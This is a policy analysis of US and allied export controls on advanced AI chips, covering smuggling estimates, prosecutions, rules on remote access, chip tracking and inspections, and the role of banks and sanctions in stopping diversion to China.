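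Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule adds up the direct and indirect stakes of all listed owners to decide whether they own half of a company. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the licence requirement applies to that firm too. A single listed owner with 49% would not trigger the rule. One trade lawyer predicted to Reuters that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue", and said that companies might restructure to escape the rule.

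The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a deal in which China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. The rule will take effect again after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. Until then, exporters who know that a buyer has listed owners must still investigate.

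China has copied much of this system. Its suspended rare-earth rule works like the *de minimis* test, but the threshold is 0.1%, while the American one is usually 25%. The Chinese rule would cover a $200 motor containing 20 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths, whereas the American test would require $50 of controlled parts. China's claim over magnets made with Chinese methods resembles the foreign direct product rule.

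China also has a list of foreign companies that may not receive dual-use goods. It put 16 American companies on the list in April 2025 and later suspended the measure. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension for two months, but exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

Governments write such rules alone partly because the international alternative is slow. The main forum for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of goods to control and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Every member, including Russia, has to consent to a change in the lists. China is not a member, so it has no vote on the lists and no commitment to follow them. The group can agree to restrict goods that no member wants to sell to terrorists, but it is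 badly suited to restricting one of its own members. If the United States were the developer state, for example, it could veto any new listing.

In October 2023, the United States tightened its export rules without waiting for consensus. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS extended licensing requirements for advanced chips to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing them to China. BIS also changed its equipment rules, apparently to align them with Dutch and Japanese ones. Washington could act quickly this way, but it had no assurance that transit countries would help enforce rules they had not agreed to.

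### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Later estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI cover several years and have medians of 452,000 and 660,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. These medians imply that smuggling supplied somewhere between a sixth and a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

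Court cases give firmer evidence, but of much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said that the network falsified paperwork about the goods and their buyers, and that workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

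In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. The indictment alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing that many would go on to China, and that they showed inspectors dummy servers in place of the missing ones. Super Micro itself was not a defendant.

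Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that the authorities have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. It summarises a November statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has built data centres across Southeast Asia for Chinese customers. None of the 17 has been publicly identified as a Megaspeed defendant, and the agencies have announced no charges against the company.

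The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June American agents and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation.

Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, and a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's ban. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. In Singapore, police did not find enough evidence that anyone had made false statements about server purchases, but inquiries into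 Megaspeed and six people continue, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026).

Decisions in Washington may have delayed the investigation. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025, alarming some of them, and that the department later paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request. The newspaper did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision. Other agencies had reportedly proposed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, without success.

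BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports an objection from Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the US National Security Council, that BIS had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so the company might still get chips made abroad. He may be overstating the gap, because since 19 November advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand have needed a licence unless they are for a company headquartered in the US.

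To compare these cases with the estimates, the table converts dollars into chips at the late-2025 price of about $37,000 per H200.

| Case | Value of goods | Approximate number of chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 4,300 | Guilty pleas by one company and its owner |
| Server indictment, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | 68,000 | Charges |
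| Arrest of a Californian man | More than $300 million | 8,000 | Charges |
| Megaspeed | About $2 billion | 54,000 | Allegation, no charges |

Even if every allegation were true and every server had reached China, these cases would account for only about 134,000 chips, a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate. It seems more likely that the authorities have missed most of the trade than that the estimates are too high, because investigators have publicly pursued only a handful of networks and smuggling is so profitable. The unofficial Chinese price of an H200 server had tripled in a year, so a smuggler who could still buy at the old price would break even after losing two shipments out of three. Occasional seizures won't make smuggling unprofitable, although the prospect of prison may still deter people.

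### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting access over the internet to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the ban did not explicitly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and that data centres there served Chinese customers. A US senator cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

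The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's median estimate for the end of 2025 is higher, at 37%, but the low end of its range for rented capacity would also be a quarter of the total. By either estimate, renting is at least as important as smuggling.

For a coalition, a developer state that rents chips is in some ways better than one that smuggles them. Rented chips stay in countries that the coalition may be able to influence, and their owners can end the lease as soon as a government tells them to. The coalition cannot recover smuggled chips, so it would lose some of this leverage if a ban on renting pushed Chinese companies to smuggle more. But a renter can train a model before anyone decides to cut it off, and then take the finished model home as a file. Leases are therefore tolerable only while the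 models they can produce are not yet dangerous.

### The November 2026 rule

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 of *aggregate TPP* to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores, and the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Officials consider applications case by case.

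Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among several buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, so a Thai data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it starts serving a large Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

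To find out who the end customers are, sellers must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre won't answer, the authorities will presume the seller knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

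A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report to BIS, which Katten says they must do monthly. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for transactions among approved companies. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip purchases.

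The other main exemption covers computing used exclusively for *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS is not worried about ranking videos, but the same chips can train a language model, and an outsider would have trouble telling which of the two a data centre was doing. ByteDance also has a real need for very large recommender systems.

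If the authorities enforced the rule strictly, it would seriously hinder renting at China's present scale. Replacing a million rented H100-equivalents in lots of 750 would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. But the rule seems to apply only to chips in data centres abroad, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. BIS could also grant many licences.

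The American threshold is much too high for a coalition that wants to halt AI development. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A company could stay within the threshold and, in about 39 days, complete a training run that reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power.

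BIS now says the 2023 rule always covered some rentals, including cases where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Many will probably argue they relied on the earlier advice. A coalition could avoid such a dispute by explicitly covering remote access in its members' laws from the start.

### Tracking chips and inspecting buyers

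BIS could enforce all these rules better if it knew where the chips were, which is the purpose of the tracking requirement in the Chip Security Act. The simplest method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it can be at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer.

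The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or a machine in Singapore could reply in its place. A late reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since network congestion can also delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but cannot show where a missing one has gone. This is still useful because inspectors would know which data centres to visit.

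Location checks don't prevent renting, since a rented chip is where its owner said it would be. They also won't help with chips already in China unless those chips can run the software and their owners agree to install it. Beijing may object on security grounds, as it did to the H20, and would have a stronger case against a chip that reports its position to Americans. That objection would probably worry Nvidia, but it needn't much worry a coalition that wants the developer state to have fewer chips.

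Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and its owner has secretly sold 1,000. If an inspector chooses 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. If only 100 are missing, the chance is 26%, and the inspector needs a sample of about 300 to reach 95%. The dummy servers in the March indictment suggest that inspectors should also verify the chips' identities, perhaps with the same secret key.

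BIS has reportedly relied on a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a shortage that looks inexpensive to fix. If a team of two visited 100 sites a year, 20 teams could inspect 500 data centres four times each. At an assumed $500,000 a team, they would cost $10 million a year. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $24 billion at $37,000 each, so the inspectors would be worth their cost even if they prevented only a small fraction of the smuggling. They would still need the host country's permission, however, and cooperation like Singapore's in the Megaspeed case may be hard to obtain elsewhere. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare those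 disclosures with exporters' records.

Employees of smugglers and data centres often know things that an inspector would need months to discover. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. In a case the size of Operation Gatekeeper, the maximum fine would be $320 million and the reward between $32 million and $96 million, a strong incentive for people in the network to report it. The government would have to collect the fine before paying the reward, which is difficult when the guilty company is a foreign shell without money. A fund that guaranteed a minimum reward would avoid this problem at little cost.

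Rewards and inspections seem the best first steps, because they work on chips that manufacturers have already sold and need no new hardware. They would probably reduce large-scale smuggling to China considerably, but would do less against a small state that wanted only a few thousand chips for a single project. A network as small as the one in Operation Gatekeeper could supply most of those chips before anyone noticed.

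## How banks check payments for controlled goods

A smuggled chip can be hidden for years, but the payment for it leaves records at several banks. According to the law firm MassPoint PLLC, BIS stressed when it published guidance for banks in October 2024 that every export has a related financial transaction. That is slightly overstated, because a company can move servers between its own subsidiaries without paying for each shipment. Still, most smugglers buy from strangers who expect a bank transfer. Whether banks can stop them depends on how much information about the goods can be learned from a payment.

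### One payment for twenty servers

Suppose a dealer in Malaysia buys 20 servers, each with eight H200 chips, from an assembler in Taiwan for $6 million. The contract lists the model, the price and the delivery date, and may name the final user. The companies' banks normally see the contract only if one of the companies asks for a loan.

If the two companies don't trust each other, they can use a *letter of credit*. The dealer's bank in Kuala Lumpur promises to pay once the assembler presents certain documents, usually an invoice, a packing list and a transport document. These contain names, addresses and sometimes product codes. Bank staff compare the documents with the terms of the letter, but they don't inspect the goods, and the standard international rules don't require them to. If the letter and the invoice both describe the servers as "adapters", the documents match and the bank pays.

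Most trade is done on *open account*, a cheaper method in which the seller ships first and the buyer pays later, often after a month or more. The banks then see only a payment instruction, which may give an invoice number but no description of the goods.

The Kuala Lumpur bank sends its payment message over SWIFT, a network that carries instructions between banks but holds no money. The message contains the amount, the names and account numbers of the dealer and the assembler, and usually their addresses. The sender can add a note about the payment's purpose, traditionally up to 140 characters. Nobody has to include the goods' export classification or the name of a company that will later buy or rent the servers.

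Because the price is in dollars, the payment passes through New York, where both banks have correspondent accounts. If they use the same American bank, it moves $6 million from one account to the other. Otherwise, their two American banks settle over a dollar payment system. An American bank knows its foreign client banks fairly well, but may know nothing about the dealer beyond what is in the payment message.

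A letter of credit can give a bank some control over the goods. For sea freight, the buyer needs the bill of lading, a document that entitles its holder to collect the cargo, and the bank can keep it until the buyer pays. Servers often travel by air, and an air waybill gives no such right, so a bank that wants security may have the shipment addressed to itself. In an open account sale, where the goods are shipped before payment is due, the servers may have been in the dealer's warehouse for weeks before the bank hears of them. If the dealer then sells them to a company in Shenzhen for renminbi, that payment may never pass through an American bank.

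*Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published in September 2023 by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that collects such data, analysed 333 reports from American banks of suspected evasion of the export controls on Russia. In most cases the transaction details did not specify the exact item, and the banks had to work out the customer's industry from their own records or public sources.

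A bank can learn more from a series of payments than from any single one. For example, an American maker of fluid-transfer parts received money from Russia until October 2022, then began receiving payments from a company in Central Asia. The change was possibly a way to get around the controls, and the manufacturer's bank could notice it without knowing what was shipped.

### Banks' legal duties

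American banks must file a *suspicious activity report* if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves a crime, including evading export controls. They ask new customers about their business, owners and expected payments so that they can recognise unusual behaviour. They also compare names with government lists.

General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules forbids anyone, including banks anywhere in the world, to finance or otherwise service goods covered by those rules while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. *Knowledge* includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and the authorities can infer it if a bank disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning the facts. A Malaysian bank could therefore break American law by financing a shipment of Nvidia chips that it had good reason to think was going to China.

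BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024) describes how a bank can avoid this. BIS accepts that banks usually have too little information to assess each payment before it goes through, and asks them to check customers regularly and review payments afterwards. It considers some warning signs strong enough to amount to knowledge by themselves:

- a customer who refuses to give details about the final user, the use or the company's owners
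- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted list
- a company that shares an address with a listed party, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion
- a last-minute change that sends a payment through a different country or company

If the bank can't find an innocent explanation, BIS advises it to refuse further transactions with the parties involved. By then the original payment has gone through, so the system mainly catches people who use the same company more than once. Some smuggling networks have reportedly used the same companies for years, so the checks can still work against them.

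BIS recommends that banks immediately screen cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, but only against a narrow set of names. These include people who have lost their export privileges, military-intelligence bodies, and certain companies on the Entity List. If a name matches, the bank should hold the payment until it has established that the export is lawful. Banks needn't ask for extra names just to screen them. Being on the Entity List doesn't alone bar a company from having a bank account, although BIS wants banks to give the listing heavy weight.

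Banks can find it hard to establish that an export is lawful, because exporters know much more than they do about whether the goods need a licence, and BIS does not confirm to third parties that a licence exists. The bank has to ask its customer for a copy. It can also use the application number to check the status online, which should make an invented licence fairly easy to spot.

BIS sometimes responds to a suspicious activity report by giving the bank more information. The bank then knows enough to be liable for handling future payments, and BIS expects it to stop handling them, if necessary by closing the account.

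The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks the 2024 guidance was the first time BIS formally indicated that it could take action against banks directly. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* (2022) had already warned banks that they might be liable under General Prohibition 10. The defendants in the main AI chip cases are traders and their companies, so BIS seems to rely more on banks' fear of prosecution than on prosecuting them.

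### The alerts of 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert about exports to Russia and Belarus. It listed 22 warning signs and the goods that especially worried BIS, each with its export control classification number. Integrated circuits, for instance, came under 3A001, 3A991 and 5A991, and machines for making chips under 3B001 and 3B991. A bank can use these numbers when it has the shipping papers for a letter of credit, but they are almost useless when it has only a payment message.

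The warning signs mostly concern the companies involved and the route the goods take. Crowell & Moring mention freight firms that appear as the final customer, companies with little or no internet presence, and goods once bound for Russia that suddenly go to a third country. A supplement in May 2023 added nine international customs codes. The code for processors covers both an AI chip and the controller in a washing machine, so it does little to narrow the search.

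The alerts also asked banks to put the keyword "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in their reports. This probably helped as much as the warning signs, because American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year and previously had no uniform way to mark the ones about export controls. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, said his analysts had to "hunt through haystacks" of reports, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

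FinCEN and BIS's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a notice issued that November, extended the scheme to the rest of the world with the keyword "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT". It names AI chips and graphics processors among the goods that banks should look out for. The new warning signs include a customer who pays far above the market price, a purchase that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, and a letter of credit under which the goods are addressed to the bank and no document names the final user. The last sign will also appear in honest trade, because a bank may want the goods addressed to itself as security.

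Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes cases that show several of these signs. Prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, a Californian company, exported AI chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025. The company was founded 20 days after the chips began to need a licence. Its export papers listed freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, yet it received about $1 million from a company in China. In another case, a Florida company called Janford Realtor ordered AI chips and allegedly brought in nearly $4 million from China. Its name suggests an estate agency, so a bank could reasonably have questioned the chip purchases.

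These signs are obvious in hindsight, when investigators can compare the bank records with the export papers. ALX's bank could see money arriving from China, but in an open-account sale it might never have seen a document that named Singapore.

FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* lists no public notice specifically about AI chips up to September 2025. BIS published warning signs for the chip trade in May 2025, but mainly for companies that sell chips or run data centres. FinCEN and BIS could issue a joint notice to banks with recent examples of chip smuggling at very little cost.

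### How many reports led to action

The 333 reports that FinCEN analysed covered just over a year and almost $1 billion of suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million per report. A trade lawyer quoted in Atkins's *Banks Report U.S. $1BN of Suspected Russian Export Control Evasion* thought the total was high and pointed out that it included only what banks had detected. But the total may be inflated, because it includes attempted payments and reports that amend earlier ones.

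In May 2023, Axelrod said that BIS had found one in three of the reports with the Russian keyword useful and had acted on them in some way, according to *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). By December 2024, analysts had reviewed over 1,400 reports with either keyword and acted on more than 160, or about one in nine, according to *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024).

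The share may have fallen because the global keyword attracted vaguer reports, or because banks began reporting more doubtful cases to protect themselves. Axelrod may also have calculated the two figures differently. In the later figure, acting on a report meant sending agents a new lead, advancing an existing case or preparing an addition to the Entity List. He did not say how many of the 160 ended in a conviction, so the figures don't show how much smuggling the reports prevented.

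One useful report in nine is still a good rate for an agency as small as BIS, which then had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts. American companies made more than 32 million exports of dual-use goods in 2021, or 800,000 for each analyst. Congress has since approved a 23% increase in the BIS budget for 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but that won't change the number of exports per analyst much.

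### Why most alarms are false

Automatic screening is far less accurate than these figures suggest, because bank staff review the alerts and report only the suspicious ones. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is illegal, and a screening program flags 90% of illegal payments and 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million payments, it would flag 90 of the 100 illegal ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 lawful ones. Only about one alert in 112 would be for an illegal payment.

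In general, if *p* is the share of payments that are illegal, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

*share of alerts that are real = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]*

| Illegal payments | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 1 in 112 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | about 1 in 2 |

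Catching every illegal payment would hardly improve the odds that a flagged payment is illegal, but cutting false alarms tenfold would improve them a great deal. The last row shows the gain if a bank could pick out a small group of payments of which 1% were illegal, such as those for AI servers sent through certain countries. Almost half of the payments the same mediocre program flagged in that group would be illegal.

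A bank that can't pick out the risky payments may drop a whole class of customers, which bankers call *de-risking*. Suppose a bank earns $5,000 a year from each of 200 electronics dealers in a transit country, or $1 million in all. It suspects that one of them is a smuggler but can't tell which. If the smuggler's account has a one-in-fifty chance each year of costing the bank $60 million in fines and legal fees, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year. Closing all 200 accounts would therefore save the bank $200,000 a year on average.

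The 199 lawful dealers then have to find another bank, probably a slower and more expensive one. If this costs each dealer $10,000 a year, together they lose almost $2 million, about ten times what the bank saves. These numbers are invented, but a bank does not bear the costs it imposes on the customers it drops. American law also forbids banks to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report, so a dealer may never learn what went wrong or get a chance to explain.

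Over-compliance has some benefit for a coalition, because if every large bank refused to serve small dealers in AI servers, smugglers would have a harder time too. But some smugglers would move from ordinary bank accounts, which leave records that investigators can demand, to channels that the authorities can't see as well. National Law Review's *FinCEN's IRGC Alert* describes how Iran's Revolutionary Guards move money through exchange houses and front companies in other countries, and says their helpers probably also use *stablecoins*, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

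In 2026 American regulators proposed to focus more on "significant or systemic" failures by banks and less on isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This should reduce the pressure on banks to drop lawful customers, but it could also make them less careful about a single odd payment, and a small smuggling network may produce nothing more than that. FinCEN could reduce this risk by making AI chips one of its priorities, since the proposals would require banks to include those priorities in their risk assessments.

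### What would have to change for AI goods

AI servers should be easier for banks to watch than most of the goods that Russia has smuggled. Only a few manufacturers make them, and one server costs as much as a house. The manufacturer's bank knows what its customer sells, so the first sale is fairly visible. Resales by dealers are harder to watch because the next bank sees only a transfer between two unfamiliar companies.

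Distinct product codes would help banks check resales. American export rules already classify computers containing advanced chips as 4A090, but payment messages don't include that classification. International customs codes group AI servers with ordinary ones. Governments revise those codes only about every five years, and the next edition takes effect in January 2028, but each country can add its own digits much sooner. A coalition could also require payment messages to include the export classification and licence number, since SWIFT's newer format has room for such structured data.

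A dishonest dealer would enter a false code. The smuggling network in Operation Gatekeeper called its chips "adapters" and "contactor controllers" on its shipping papers. But a false code gives prosecutors clear evidence of intent, and a bank can compare it with the price, since $37,000 would be unusual for an adapter.

Ownership registers could show who is behind a new dealer. American companies had to begin reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024, and it soon had more than 1.7 million reports, according to WTTL's *Andrea Gacki Recaps FinCEN Progress*. But FinCEN ended the requirement for US companies in August 2026. The loss probably matters more to investigators than to banks, because FinCEN had planned to open the register to federal agencies first. A smuggler could also get around a register by paying a cousin to appear as the owner. Even so, a register would help a coalition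 trace the small American companies involved in several chip cases.

Another retreat matters less here because it concerns payments too small to buy an AI server. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn a proposal to lower the threshold for collecting identifying information on international payments to $250 from $3,000.

Lenders can check how chips will be used much more thoroughly than banks that only pass on payments. Before financing a data centre, a lender can ask for the building plans, the power contract, the leases and the serial numbers of the chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster recommends checking that a buyer has enough power, cooling and space for the hardware. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a company that orders 1,000 servers needs at least 10 megawatts. If its site has only a 2-megawatt connection,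 it can run at most 200 of them, and the lender should ask where the other 800 are going.

The loan agreement could require the borrower to report new tenants and let inspectors count the chips. The lender would have its own reason to insist on these terms, because the chips are its collateral. Of the measures discussed here, this looks the most promising for large data centres. It would not affect companies rich enough to pay in cash, including some of China's biggest internet firms.

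Freight firms and insurers have records that banks don't. A freight firm knows the weight of the boxes and the address where it delivered them. An insurer knows their declared value, which the owner has good reason to state honestly because a claim for lost cargo might otherwise fail. If the customs form describes $5,000 worth of adapters and the insurance policy covers $300,000, someone is lying about the shipment. Different companies hold these records, often in different countries. General Prohibition 10 already covers people who transport, forward or store goods in knowing violation of the rules. A coalition could add a duty to report suspicious shipments under the same keyword that banks use, so that one analyst could see the payment, the policy and the delivery address together.

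These checks would work much less well if the United States were the developer state. The reports go to the US Treasury, which would have no reason to share them with the coalition, and American banks would have no duty to look for payments that their government welcomed. The coalition would have to rely on the manufacturers' banks in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those banks could easily identify direct sales to American companies, but resales through Mexico or Canada would be harder to spot because the dollar payments would pass through New York, where American institutions would hold the records.

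## Cutting importers, exporters and their banks off from the financial system

A bank that is only required to look for suspicious payments risks little by doing it badly. Governments therefore also threaten to punish the companies that trade in forbidden goods and the banks that serve them. Secondary sanctions extend this threat to countries where the trade is legal. They can work because a foreign bank may value its access to dollars more than any single customer. The United States has used such threats far more than any other government, so most of the evidence comes from its sanctions on Russia and Iran.

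### What each sanction does the next morning

The mildest step is to block a trading company. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, does this by adding the company to its list of Specially Designated Nationals. If the Malaysian dealer's $6 million payment to the Taiwanese assembler reaches New York the morning after OFAC lists the dealer, the American bank has to put the money in a frozen account. Neither company can get the money unless OFAC grants a licence, so if the assembler has already shipped the servers, it is left without the goods or the payment.

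A dealer can register a new company within days, so OFAC tries to list whole networks. The US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* describes one built around Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong trading company that bought laser equipment and other sensitive goods for an Iranian military university. OFAC listed the people who ran it, several related companies, and seven companies that had sent money to it or an affiliate. AI chip smugglers also rely on small trading companies in Asian hubs, so OFAC could probably list their networks in the same way.

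A harsher step is to act against the dealer's bank. OFAC can restrict the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, for example by banning trade finance through them, or forbid American banks to keep them at all. According to National Law Review, OFAC puts banks that lose their accounts on a public register, the CAPTA List. The bank keeps its property, but the dealer can no longer send dollars through it and must find another bank or persuade the assembler to take another currency. Customers who have nothing to do with chips, such as a furniture exporter, can no longer receive dollars from abroad through the bank either.

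FinCEN has a similar power under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. It can find that a foreign bank is a "primary money laundering concern" and propose a rule restricting American banks' dealings with it. In August 2026 it proposed such a rule against the branches of Egypt's Banque Misr in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the rule would bar American banks from keeping accounts for those branches and require them to guard against handling the branches' payments through other foreign banks' accounts. Otherwise the branches could still send dollars through those other banks.

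A Section 311 proposal is not binding until FinCEN issues the final rule, but other banks often cut ties with the targeted bank at once, so an importer's payment through it may fail the next morning. ABLV, a large Latvian bank, collapsed within two weeks of such a proposal in 2018. An exporter waiting for money from a targeted bank has reason to try to collect it immediately.

OFAC can also block the bank itself, as it did with Turkey's Golden Global Bank in September 2026. Americans must then freeze any of the bank's property they hold, and foreign banks that handle significant transactions for it risk losing their own American accounts, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*. An importer who uses the blocked bank will struggle to pay in any major currency, and the bank may be unable to pay an exporter who holds its letter of credit.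 OFAC sometimes allows time to end existing business, as it did when it blocked Iraq's International Development Bank (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026)).

Removal from SWIFT, the messaging network, affects payments in every currency, though it is not clearly harsher than blocking. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, so the European Union can order it to disconnect a bank, as it did with Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian ones in 2022. The disconnected bank keeps its money and accounts, but its staff have to send payment instructions by email or another network, and the receiving bank has to check each one by hand. The importer's payment may take weeks, and the exporter may not ship until it arrives.

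Disconnecting banks from SWIFT is easy to reverse, which makes it useful for bargaining. Iranian banks regained access in 2016, according to a timeline in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021). Payments can still get through if the EU disconnects only some of a country's banks. The Free Russia Foundation counts about 200 smaller Russian banks that remained on SWIFT after the large ones lost access.

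### When a bank drops a customer

A bank compares what it earns from a risky trade with what it might lose. It will drop the trade if

*p × V > R*

where *R* is the profit from the trade, *V* is the value of the bank's dollar business, and *p* is the chance that the trade will cost the bank that business. A large bank might earn $1 million from dealers in controlled goods and have $500 million of dollar business at stake. It should drop the dealers if *p* is above 1 / 500, or 0.2%. This is how Washington can influence banks that it has never investigated.

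The chance *p* is the chance that Washington discovers such a relationship multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If Washington discovered one in ten and punished one in fifty of those, *p* would be 0.2%. Rewards should make discovery more likely, and FinCEN already offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, according to Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting "Operation Economic Outcast" To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026).

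A small regional bank with no dollar business can't be deterred this way. Its *V* is zero, so *p × V* is zero however likely punishment is, and it can take on the dealers the large bank has dropped. It can probably charge them more, because they have few other choices.

The small bank may still need a larger one to clear its local-currency payments. If the large bank earns $2 million a year from this service, it should stop once it sees more than a 0.4% chance of losing its $500 million of dollar business. Washington could therefore pressure the small bank through the large one, but only if the large bank believed the threat.

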